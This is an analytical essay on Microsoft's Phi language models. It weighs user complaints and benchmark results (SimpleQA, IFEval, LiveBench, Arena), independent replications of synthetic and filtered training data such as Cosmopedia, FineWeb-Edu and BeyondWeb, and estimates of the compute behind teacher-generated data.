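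The most detailed complaint about phi-4 comes from phil111, in *I Don't Understand This Model*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page. phil111 had tested more than 100 models on private questions about very popular films, music, sport and similar topics. Phi-4 scored below Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and even Llama 3.2 3B, which is about a fifth of phi-4's size. It also answered some ordinary questions in JSON, a data format meant for programs. Another user in the thread complained that phi-4 ignored simple requests, added explanations and repeated its answers. But a third, who had found it excellent after days of use on many tasks, argued that nobody should expect a small model to be an encyclopedia.

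Readers cannot check most of these reports. When someone asked phil111 for examples of the bad output, phil111 told them to try the model themselves. In a second thread, *SimpleQA score*, frappuccino asked whether phi-4's 3.0 on that test was real, and the reply repeats phil111's complaints so closely that the same person may have written it. Software settings can also make a model look worse than it is. phil111 mentions that phi-4 scored only 6 for instruction-following on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and suspects a fault in the evaluation, since Microsoft reports 63. Still, the complaints are specific enough to compare with measurements, particularly those about factual recall and following instructions.

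### Scores outside mathematics and science

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Microsoft's own measurements. The table below shows scores on SimpleQA (factual recall), IFEval (instruction-following) and LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions so that models cannot have trained on them. It also includes MATH for contrast.

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
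|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| LiveBench | 47.6 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 74.6 |

Phi-4 has the highest MATH score in the table but the lowest SimpleQA and IFEval scores. Its LiveBench score is about what one would expect from a good model of its size, one point above Qwen's and ten below Llama 3.3's. Someone who chose phi-4 for its MATH score could reasonably feel misled by its LiveBench score, though both are probably accurate.

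Phi-4 roughly matches Qwen on long-document tests, which are closer to office work. Abdin and colleagues tested both models on tasks from the HELMET benchmark, with inputs of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Phi-4 did better at ranking documents by relevance (65.3 to 58.2 on the shorter inputs) and at answering questions about a long text (26.7 to 24.7). At summarising legal documents, it was about a point ahead on the shorter inputs and about two points behind on the longer ones.

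Phi-4 did worst of the five models at answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia pages, scoring 58.1 on the shorter inputs against Qwen's 62.2 and Llama 3.3's 65.3. Microsoft suggests adding a search engine to make up for phi-4's poor recall of facts. Search would help, but phi-4 also uses the retrieved pages less effectively than the other models do.

### Voters and outside evaluators

Chatbot Arena is the best-known attempt to measure what users prefer. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

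P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

LMSYS's *Chat with Open Large Language Models* (2024) ranked the version of Phi-3 Mini that accepts long inputs 104th of 145 models on 17 September 2024. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 200 points above wins about 76%.

A Hacker News commenter averaged the benchmark scores in Microsoft's phi-3 report and got 71.2 for Phi-3 Mini, 69.9 for the much larger Mixtral 8x7B and 68.0 for Llama 3 8B. In Chatbot Arena's English-language ratings for April 2024, which are based on user votes, Llama 3 8B had 1161 points, between two versions of GPT-4 with 1148 and 1166. Voters therefore probably placed it well above Phi-3 Mini, reversing the benchmark order. But voters also reward pleasant writing. Another commenter guessed that style alone could be worth 100 to 200 points, and a third pointed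 out that Llama 3 often opens by complimenting the question. Some large developers have also tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best score.

Independent test scores agree with Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Phi-4* gives the model 129 on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, level with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Phi-4 ranked 7th of 85 models on the index when it came out and has since fallen to 159th of 240. Epoch lists 56% on GPQA, matching Microsoft's figure, and 65% on the hardest MATH problems, 15 points above GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's SimpleQA score is 13 times Phi-4's, and its IFEval score is 22 points higher, so the two models are equal only on the mix of skills the index covers.

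Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, tried to measure how far public benchmarks flatter each model. They built private multiple-choice tests from recent scientific papers, for example by shuffling the sentences of a passage and asking for the right order. Their rankings agreed fairly well with the Arena's, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76. For a public score P and a private score Q in the same subject, they define the overestimate as

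2 · (P − Q) / (P + Q)

and average it over subjects, with a similar term for tests that have no counterpart. They conclude that the Phi and Qwen series are the most overestimated, some by more than 100%.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The published example of a sentence-ordering question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Phi-1.5, phi-2 and Llama 3 8B all scored 21 to 25%, so their results were barely distinguishable from guessing. Phi-3 Mini scored 3 to 7%, and Phi-4-reasoning 1 to 3%.

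Phi-4-reasoning scored too low in Liang and colleagues' test for lack of knowledge to explain it, so it must have failed to give answers in the required form. Liang and colleagues cut off every answer after 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches, whereas Phi-4-reasoning writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The same thing probably happened to Qwen3-14B, which scored about 5% while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. These failures inflate the overestimate, which measures how far a model's public score exceeds its private score. If the public score is 80, the overestimate is 1.05 for a private score of 25 and 1.76 for a private score of 5. The result is some evidence that Phi models handle unfamiliar formats badly, but little evidence about what they know.

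### Where the weaknesses come from

Size limits how many facts a model can store, and Phi's training data reduced the number further. In Microsoft's ablations, models trained without ordinary web pages lost up to 15 points on a trivia test. Abdin and colleagues call inventing facts phi-4's fundamental weakness. If a user asks "Who is X?" about a plausible name that belongs to nobody in particular, the model sometimes makes up a biography. phil111 adds that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU hide the problem, because recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it. Microsoft's team acknowledges that clever guessing can raise scores on such tests.

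Phi-4's weak instruction-following, by contrast, came mainly from its training data. Abdin and colleagues call its performance on IFEval a real weakness. They say the model may not follow a required table layout, bullet structure or style, partly because its synthetic data favoured questions and reasoning over instructions. They were confident that suitable data would fix the problem.

In the later report on the reasoning models, Abdin and colleagues reported that Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 22 points higher than phi-4 on the instruction-following test IFEval, which would put it at about 85, level with GPT-4o. It also gained 16 points on a test of reasoning over long texts and 10 on ArenaHard. Both models have the same number of parameters, so phi-4's weaker IFEval score was not due to its size. Part of the improvement may come from the extra tokens the new model spends on each answer.

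Microsoft also tuned phi-4 for single-turn queries, in which a user asks one question and gets one answer. Conversations in which the user corrects the model or refers back to an earlier point are a different task, which most benchmarks don't test. Because its training data contains many step-by-step solutions, phi-4 sometimes gives long, elaborate answers to simple questions. It can also make simple errors despite this practice in reasoning, such as answering 9.9 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is smaller.

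The early models also needed prompts that resembled their training data. Grammatical mistakes, which real users make all the time, confused phi-1, and Gunasekar and colleagues show other failures. One prompt described a point whose x-coordinate "stays unchanged" in one of three possible moves, and phi-1 wrote code that set x to zero. It wrote correct code when the wording was "x stays at x". Another prompt asked for a window with two text fields, and phi-1 made three. The team suspected that its filter had caused part of the trouble with ordinary language by removing the untidy text from which a model learns to handle ambiguity.

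Like phi-1, Phi-3 Mini was sensitive to how a prompt was written. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions that putting two hash signs before the question noticeably raised the model's scores on many benchmarks. Microsoft left the signs out of its tests, so they did not raise the published scores. But a model that improves noticeably with two extra characters will also perform differently depending on how users phrase their questions, and people who type casually will often get its weaker answers.

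### Microsoft's reply on SimpleQA

Abdin and colleagues dispute what phi-4's SimpleQA score of 3.0 means. They say phi-4 behaves better on the benchmark than Qwen, that their base model scored higher than Qwen, and that they gave up points to make the model more useful.

Phi-4 originally almost never responded that it didn't know an answer. Asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player in the world, it would make up a name. The team then trained it to refuse trivia questions that it usually got wrong, as well as unanswerable questions, such as when a fictitious Edgar Greenwood crossed the Atlantic. For questions that it sometimes answered correctly, the team trained it to prefer the right answer to a refusal.

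SimpleQA's usual score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, the score simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses, gets 6% of questions right and 94% wrong, and scores 6%. If it learns to refuse 94% of the questions and gets half of the rest right, its correct answers fall to 3% and its score drops to just under 6%. Users would prefer the model that refuses, because it gives 3 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 94.

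Under the formula, refusing does not lower the score by itself. A model that refused only the questions it would have got wrong would score higher, because it would attempt fewer questions and get the same number right. Phi-4's score fell, so it must have lost correct answers. Its base model attempted nearly every question, so its score of more than 5.4 means that it got more than 5.4% of them right. The final model's score of 3.0 corresponds to between 1.5% and 3% right, depending on how many it attempted. Training therefore removed almost half of phi-4's correct answers, or more. Some had been lucky guesses, as Microsoft says, but others may have been facts that the model had learned but stopped giving.

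Independent evidence supports the general trade-off between avoiding invented answers and giving correct ones. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented answers, finds that Llama 3.1 8B invents far fewer answers than models of similar size (48%, against 85% for Qwen 2.5 7B), but also misses some correct answers because it often refuses to respond.

Microsoft's reply accounts for the gap between phi-4 and Qwen, because phi-4's base model was ahead of Qwen. It also fits Li's test of obscure facts, on which phi-4 did about as well as its size predicts. But phi-4 trails Llama 3.3 by 18 points, and size must explain most of that gap, because Abdin and colleagues say small models can answer at most 5 to 10% of SimpleQA questions. The reply doesn't help a user who gets a confident false biography, either. The team used trivia questions to train phi-4 to refuse, but phil111 says it never admitted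 ignorance in private tests. If both accounts are right, the model learned to refuse mainly when a question looks like trivia.

A similar argument applies to DROP, the reading test on which phi-4 trails Qwen by ten points. Abdin and colleagues say the reported score does not reflect the model's real performance, and their figures give this some support. Phi-4 scored 86.1 after the first round of preference training, slightly above Qwen's 85.5, and fell to 75.5 only after the round in which GPT-4o judged whole answers. The later round probably changed how phi-4 words its answers more than how well it reads.

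### A leaked test and a narrow skill

Users tend to use "overfitting" for two problems that need different tests. Liang and colleagues distinguish contamination from biased overtraining, in which developers improve a model's performance on the tested subjects at the expense of others.

Phi models kept most of their scores on fresh mathematics questions, but these tests use the same kind of task, so they cannot detect overtraining on it. In the table above, Phi-4 ranks first on competition mathematics problems and last on following formatting instructions, although nothing suggests that its mathematics score is false.

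Liang and colleagues also tried to measure overtraining by how much a model's private scores vary between subjects such as physics and economics. The Phi models' scores varied no more than those of other models, with a spread of 0.2 to 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. But every subject used the same kinds of multiple-choice question, so the measure could not detect a model that reasons well but follows instructions badly.

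Someone who gives phi-4 clearly worded, competition-style mathematics problems one at a time can expect roughly the published accuracy, which would not be true if the score came from leaked test questions. But it is a mistake to read its MATH and GPQA scores as measures of general ability, and Microsoft encouraged that mistake by leading with comparisons to models many times its size.

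## Has anyone else obtained the same gains from better data?

Other groups have shown that better data saves training compute, though by less than the early Phi comparisons suggest. Models trained on carefully filtered or rewritten web text have needed about 3 to 10 times less compute to match models trained on ordinary web text, and about 1.5 to 3 times less to match models trained on text that had already been improved. Savings of this size could account for most of phi-4's advantage and for phi-2's advantage on general-knowledge tests. They explain only part of phi-2's advantage in mathematics and phi-1's in code, and independent studies have hardly tested either subject.

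### Open copies of the recipe

The best-known open reproduction of Phi's synthetic data is Cosmopedia, which Hugging Face released in 2024. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes it as more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B wrote them from prompts that drew on web samples and a set list of topics, an approach similar to Microsoft's for phi-1.5.

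Hugging Face then trained cosmo-1b, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. According to PromptLayer's *cosmo-1b*, the training set combined 25 billion tokens of Cosmopedia with 5 billion tokens of code and educational text. Hugging Face trained the model on this data six times, for a total of 180 billion tokens. Hugging Face's description, *cosmo 1b*, reports that the model beat TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on MMLU and three tests of school science and general knowledge. Cosmo-1b did worse than phi-1.5.

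By the 6ND estimate, training took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for cosmo-1b and about 1.2 × 10²¹ for phi-1.5. Cosmo-1b, the open copy, therefore scored lower despite using over one and a half times the compute. Hugging Face suspected that Microsoft's synthetic text was better, possibly because of the model that wrote it, the choice of topics or the prompts.

Cosmo-1b looks more impressive beside TinyLlama, which used about ten times as much compute to train on 3 trillion tokens, but most of that compute improved TinyLlama very little. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared TinyLlama with models of about the same size that had processed a tenth as many tokens. TinyLlama did no better on general questions and only one to two points better on specialised ones.

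*BeyondWeb*, a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested Cosmopedia in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training on 40% Cosmopedia and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, raised average accuracy on 14 question-answering tests by 1.5 to 2.3 points over RedPajama alone. A smaller experiment replaced Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages, written by an 8-billion-parameter model from a one-line prompt. Accuracy was 45.5% with web text, 46.7% with the summaries and 47.1% with Cosmopedia. Most of the gain from Cosmopedia's textbooks may therefore have come from packing information more tightly, which doesn't require an expert teacher.

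Pleias, another company, dropped web text altogether. *SYNTH* (2025) describes how the company started from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had marked as the most important. Small finetuned models turned these into questions with reasoned answers, conversations, editing tasks and creative writing. The models were often given the correct answer and had to write reasoning that led to it as if it had not been given. Pleias added arithmetic problems but no code, for a total of about 75 billion tokens.

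Pleias trained two very small models, Baguettotron (321 million parameters) and Monad (56 million), on less than 200 billion tokens of this data. It claims that models with similar or lower scores needed 10 to 50 times as much data, and that Baguettotron was the best in its class on MMLU, GSM8K and HotPotQA, a test of answering questions from several documents. The Phi model closest in size is phi-1-small, with 350 million parameters, but it specialises in writing code, which SYNTH leaves out.

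As with Phi, one doubt is that the training data resembles the tests. Pleias points out that MMLU, GSM8K and MATH all originate in high-school exercises, and it built SYNTH to teach that kind of skill. Unlike Microsoft, Pleias released its data, so anyone can search it for test questions.

### Filtering what people wrote

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) applied phi-1's filtering method to the open web. They started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and had Llama-3-70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a classifier on these ratings and kept the pages it scored at 3 or above, which left a 1.3-trillion-token dataset called FineWeb-Edu.

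To measure the effect, the team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, with everything else identical. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset, took about 300 billion tokens, or about eight times the compute, to reach a similar score.

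The filter also favoured pages on education, history and culture over pages on entertainment, business and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter. Penedo and colleagues set their threshold partly to protect scores on tests that depend less on school knowledge. Users who complained that phi-4 knew little about films and music may have noticed the same side effect, although Microsoft tried to correct for it.

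*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test for training data. Entrants choose text from a pool of 240 trillion web tokens, then train the same model design with the same settings. In trial runs, changing only how the text was filtered raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%, with 280 billion training tokens each time. The best filter was a simple classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words, and human judgements of quality helped little. Datasets ranked mostly the same at small and larger scales, which matters because almost all studies in this field use small models.

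A model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the team's best mixture scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. A shorter run of 280 billion tokens beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points with a seventh of the compute. Meta trained the Llama models with different methods and aims, so not all of the reduction in compute comes from the data. Still, the 6.6-fold difference from Llama 3 8B is close to the 7.5-fold difference between phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, and in both cases the model trained with less compute scored about two points lower on MMLU. Li, Fang and colleagues achieved their result by filtering web pages, without any synthetic text.

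### Rewriting web pages

Maini and colleagues used Mistral-7B to rewrite pages from the web dataset C4 in different styles, including encyclopedic prose and question-and-answer form. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal parts of original and rewritten text. They report reaching the same performance with about a third of the compute. Average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 49.4% on eight general tests and from 43.1% to 45.5% on five specialised ones.

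About two-fifths of the gain on general tests came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suspect that Mistral corrected such errors while rewriting the text, which would have added a little of its own knowledge. MMLU doesn't distinguish the models in this study, because they all scored around 25%, the result of guessing.

The experiment also separates style from content, which Microsoft's published experiments do not. Maini and colleagues rewrote the same 35 billion tokens of web pages in two styles, question-and-answer and encyclopedic. Training on the original pages mixed with the question-and-answer version gave 48.4% on the general tests, compared with 46.7% for the encyclopedic version. Both versions contained the same information, so the extra 1.7 points came from training on text that looked like the tests. *BeyondWeb* describes a similar effect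 without synthetic text, where raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4% to 50% added 0.9 points.

DatologyAI's own dataset, also called BeyondWeb, consists of web pages rewritten in many formats. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% BeyondWeb and 60% RedPajama scored 63.7% on the 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama alone. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, or 7.7 times fewer. It needed 2.7 times fewer tokens to match a model trained on a mixture with Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, which is also rewritten web text.

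The larger figure overstates BeyondWeb's advantage because RedPajama had little filtering, and DatologyAI had selected good pages before rewriting them. In a smaller experiment, mixing good web pages with random ones gave 45.6%. Rewriting the random pages raised this to 48.6%, rewriting good pages instead gave 49.2%, and the full BeyondWeb method gave 50.4%. Rewriting alone therefore accounted for 3 of the 4.8 points gained. Varied formats mattered more in longer runs, where Cosmopedia's advantage levelled off while BeyondWeb's kept growing.

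### The best share of synthetic text

The largest controlled study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mainly at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text with three kinds of text generated by Mistral-7B: encyclopedic rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, and new Phi-style textbooks written chapter by chapter from an outline. They judged each mixture by the models' average prediction error on human writing such as books, scientific papers and court opinions.

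With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. Rewritten text on its own was no faster than web text, and textbooks on their own did much worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two-thirds never did. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rewrites was about 30% at every scale the team tried. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

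These results seem to contradict Microsoft, which trained phi-4 on at least 55% synthetic text and phi-1.5 on no general web text at all. The difference probably lies in what each team measured. A model trained on little human writing will predict it badly, and Kang and colleagues left mathematics and code out of their evaluation. In Microsoft's own experiments, more synthetic text raised scores in mathematics and lowered them in trivia. The best share of synthetic text therefore depends on the skill the developer wants, and 30% is reasonable only for general text prediction. Mistral-7B may also write worse textbooks than the GPT models Microsoft used.

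Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) found that the gains from rewriting fell from 14.5% at 400 million parameters to 3.7% at 2.8 billion. But DatologyAI's gains over RedPajama stayed at about seven points from 1 to 8 billion parameters. No study in this group tested a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the evidence about a 14-billion-parameter model such as phi-4 is indirect.

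### Whether a stronger writer gives better data

A small model is enough for rewriting. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one gave no further improvement and did worse on the encyclopedic style. DatologyAI's team saw the gains flatten too, with scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% for rewriting models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It also tried four model families, including phi-4, and found that the best and worst differed by less than a point. OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores, produced the best data.

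Yu and Xiong trained a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages, using reinforcement learning to reward it for improving a page's quality while keeping its meaning, structure and length. Its rewrites produced at least twice the gain of rewrites by a prompted Llama-3.3-70B and lost fewer of the original pages' key points. This is relevant to phi-4's weak recall, because Microsoft's rewrites only partly made up for missing web pages.

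A weak model can do the rewriting because the facts are already on the page. When a model writes a textbook or a worked solution from scratch, it has to supply the facts itself, and the choice of this teacher model seems to matter more. Microsoft got better reasoning models when its teacher, o3-mini, ran at high effort rather than medium, and Hugging Face listed the choice of teacher as one possible reason cosmo-1b fell short. These findings are less certain than those on rewriting, because nobody has varied only the teacher in a large test of textbook data.

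*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside teacher model. Its procedure learns how documents in the training set relate to one another, uses those relations to write a large new corpus, and trains on the original and new documents together. Any improvement from the new corpus cannot come from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Did OpenAI train gpt-oss like Phi?

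OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and some commentators argued that it had trained them mostly on synthetic text, like the Phi models. The models did well on reasoning benchmarks but seemed weak on general knowledge, as phi-4 had. Sébastien Bubeck, who co-wrote the phi-1 and phi-4 papers, had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2024. If the commentators are right, the Phi recipe has worked at another company and on a larger scale.

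None of this is direct evidence, and OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss. *BeyondWeb* notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5, which came out in the same month as gpt-oss. That makes it likely that gpt-oss used some synthetic data, but does not show how much. It is also little evidence about Phi in particular, because *BeyondWeb* lists Qwen 2.5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text.

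The strengths and weaknesses of gpt-oss do not show whether it was trained like Phi either. On Li's test of obscure facts, gpt-oss-20b and phi-4 both scored roughly in line with their size, so the test would not distinguish a model trained like Phi from other models. Strong reasoning can also come from the last stages of training, as it did in Phi-4-reasoning. The claim about gpt-oss is a plausible guess and does not count as a replication.

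### How much compute good data replaces

Each saving in the table is the compute a model needed with the comparison data, divided by the compute it needed with the better data. These figures exclude the compute used to rate or rewrite the text.

| Better data | Comparison | Saving | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix, another open web dataset | about 8 times | MMLU |
| DataComp-LM's filtered text | Llama 3 8B (2 points ahead) | 6.6 times | MMLU |
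| DataComp-LM's filtered text | Llama 2 7B (5 points behind) | more than 7 times | MMLU |
| Half rewritten C4 | C4 | about 3 times | 13 question-answering tests |
| 40% BeyondWeb | RedPajama | 7.7 times | 14 question-answering tests |
| 40% BeyondWeb | 40% Nemotron-Synth | 2.7 times | 14 question-answering tests |
| One-third rewritten text | Unfiltered web text | 5 to 10 times | Prediction error on human writing |
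| Half RePro rewrites | Filtered web text | more than 1.5 times | 22 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning |

The RePro figure is a lower bound. Yu and Xiong trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on filtered web text for one and a half times as long as the model with rewritten text, and it still scored lower. They also assumed a shortage of good text, so they trained the web-only model on the same 14 billion tokens about six times.

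These savings are not fixed properties of a dataset. Kang and colleagues fit a scaling law to each mixture, with training tokens D in place of compute:

L = E + B / D^β

Here E is the irreducible error. To reach an error L* on ordinary web text, a model therefore needs

D = (B / (L* − E))^(1/β)

tokens. As L* approaches E, this number grows without limit. If β is 0.3, for example, better data that halves the gap between L* and E is worth ten times as many tokens. A small gain in score can thus correspond to a large saving in compute, and the saving tends to grow as training continues. The same model also explains why savings should not be multiplied together. Filtering and rewriting remove much of the same error, so eight times from one and three from the other do not make twenty-four.

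Gains in points can be compared more directly with Phi's. The next table lists phi-1.5's gain over Microsoft's web-only model alongside independent groups' gains over their own web baselines.

| Better data | Model size | Gain on ARC-Challenge | Gain on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5's synthetic text | 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| 40% BeyondWeb | 1 billion | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | 11 (all of ARC) | 4 |
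| 40% Cosmopedia | 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Half rewritten C4 | 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 0.6 |

BeyondWeb and FineWeb-Edu matched phi-1.5's gain in school science and got about 60% of its gain on MMLU. Microsoft's web-only model was already trained on filtered text, so Microsoft's gains are a little more impressive than the table suggests. But none of the gains in these studies is comparable to phi-1.5's on GSM8K. In Yu and Xiong's tests of symbolic problem solving, rewriting web pages added about one point for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Phi's gains in mathematics and code came largely from newly written exercises and explanations, and no outside group has tested those under controlled conditions.

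Figures from Li, Fang and colleagues imply that Llama 2 7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens. If the larger Llama 2 models did too, the 13-billion-parameter one, which phi-2 matched in language understanding, took about seven times phi-2's compute. Filtered web text reduced compute by at least that factor relative to Llama 2 7B, so it could explain phi-2's whole advantage in language understanding. On fresh arithmetic questions, phi-2 matched a Llama 2 model that would have taken 26 to 30 times its compute. If better data reduced compute by a factor of 3 to 10, a further factor of about 3 to 10 remains unexplained.

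Phi-4's lead is easier to explain. Its compute advantage over Llama 3.3 70B is about as large as the one Li, Fang and colleagues got over Llama 3 8B by filtering. That comparison somewhat overstates the gain from filtering, because Llama 3 8B had processed so many tokens for its size that the last of them added little. Phi-4 typically leads Qwen 2.5 14B by about five points, which is less than the nine-point difference that the choice of filter alone made on MMLU in *DataComp-LM*. Its 13-point lead on GPQA is harder to compare, since none of these studies used that test.

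Phi-1 has the largest compute advantage left to explain. If better data accounts for a 3- to 10-fold reduction in compute, phi-1-base's 22-fold advantage over Replit's code model shrinks to between 2- and 7-fold, and its 140-fold advantage over CodeGen-Mono to between 14- and 47-fold. Some of what remains may be because raw code repositories are poor teaching material, as Microsoft's own filtering experiment suggests, and some because training a model as large as CodeGen-Mono on relatively few tokens is an inefficient use of compute. The independent studies can't separate these causes because none of them studied code.

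## How much compute lies behind the teacher's output, and do compute rules count it?

Generating phi-1's synthetic text probably took about as much compute as training phi-1. For phi-4, generation probably took at least a tenth as much compute as training the model, and may have taken several times as much as training, depending on the teacher's size and how many drafts Microsoft threw away. Training the teachers took far more, but they also served other users, and there is no agreed way to divide that compute among them. When the EU decides whether a model belongs to the most powerful class, it counts some of the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher.

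### Three costs

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists three uses of compute behind a model that learns from synthetic text: training the teacher, generating the text and training the student. A model that learns from text people wrote needs only the compute for its own training. Microsoft's published figures for Phi also include only that training.

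Generation compute can be estimated in much the same way as training compute. A teacher that writes text predicts tokens but doesn't adjust its parameters, so it needs only 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token that training takes:

G ≈ 2 · N_T · D_S · k

where G is generation compute, N_T the number of parameters the teacher uses for each token and D_S the number of synthetic tokens in the final dataset. The factor k is the number of tokens the teacher processed for each token the developer kept. It covers prompts, rejected drafts and checks. Suppose a 500-token prompt produces 500-token answers and the developer keeps one answer in four. Then k is 5 if the teacher processes the prompt once, and 8 if it processes the prompt again for each answer.

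Dividing by the student's own training compute C gives

G / C ≈ (N_T / 3N) · (D_S / D) · k

where N is the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens it processed. Generation weighs most when the teacher is much larger than the student. It weighs less when the student goes over the same text many times, because the teacher has to write it only once.

### Phi-1 and phi-1.5

GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks for phi-1. If GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, as Gunasekar and colleagues list, this took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Another 180 million tokens of exercises bring the total to 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.9 × 10²⁰ for phi-1's own training. Counting generation doubles phi-1's compute even if Microsoft kept every token and processing the prompts took no compute. If discarded tokens and prompts tripled the compute used for generation, counting it would quadruple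 phi-1's total.

This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The 175 billion parameter figure is for GPT-3.5 as of November 2022, but the data came from a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, whose size OpenAI has not published. If that version was a tenth as large, generating the data took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Filtering the human-written code also took compute. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 files averaging 1,000 tokens each, or roughly 100 million tokens. If it used between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters per token, this took 5% to 50% as much compute as training phi-1. A CodeGen model then had to process every file, 35 billion tokens in all, to produce the summaries the classifier needed. With the smallest CodeGen model in Gunasekar and colleagues' table, this step would add about 6% of phi-1's training compute. With the largest, it would take almost three times as much compute as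 training phi-1.

Counting the compute behind phi-1's synthetic text reduces its advantage but doesn't eliminate it. StarCoder used about 240 times phi-1's training compute. That ratio falls to about 115 when the synthetic text is counted at k = 1, and to about 57 at k = 3.

Generation makes a bigger difference for phi-1.5, which learned from about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text. If the teacher had 175 billion parameters, generating that text took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, six times as much as phi-1.5's own training. Llama 2 7B, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, used about 70 times as much compute as phi-1.5's training, but only about 10 times as much as phi-1.5's training and data generation combined. So most of the compute behind phi-1.5 was probably outside the training run that Microsoft reported.

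Microsoft reused phi-1's data to train phi-1.5 and built phi-2 on phi-1.5, so the compute used to generate one set of synthetic text contributed to at least three models.

### Phi-4

Abdin and colleagues put phi-4's synthetic data at about 400 billion tokens. Its main teacher was GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The table gives the compute needed to generate the data for three possible teacher sizes and three values of k, with the ratio to phi-4's training compute of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in brackets.

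| Parameters the teacher uses per token | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8 × 10²² (0.1) | 2.4 × 10²³ (0.3) | 8 × 10²³ (1) |
| 300 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ (0.3) | 7.2 × 10²³ (0.9) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ (3) |
| 1 trillion | 8 × 10²³ (1) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ (3) | 8 × 10²⁴ (10) |

A k of 1 is unrealistic for phi-4, because source passages, self-revision, repeated answers and rejected code all used tokens that never reached the dataset. Values between 3 and 10 seem more likely, though Microsoft hasn't published the data needed to determine k.

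The number of tokens is uncertain too. Synthetic text and web rewrites together make up 580 billion unique tokens of the pretraining mixture. If the 400 billion figure leaves out some of the rewrites, including them all would raise the estimates by almost half. But a small model can rewrite web pages well enough, and if Microsoft used one, those tokens took little compute to generate.

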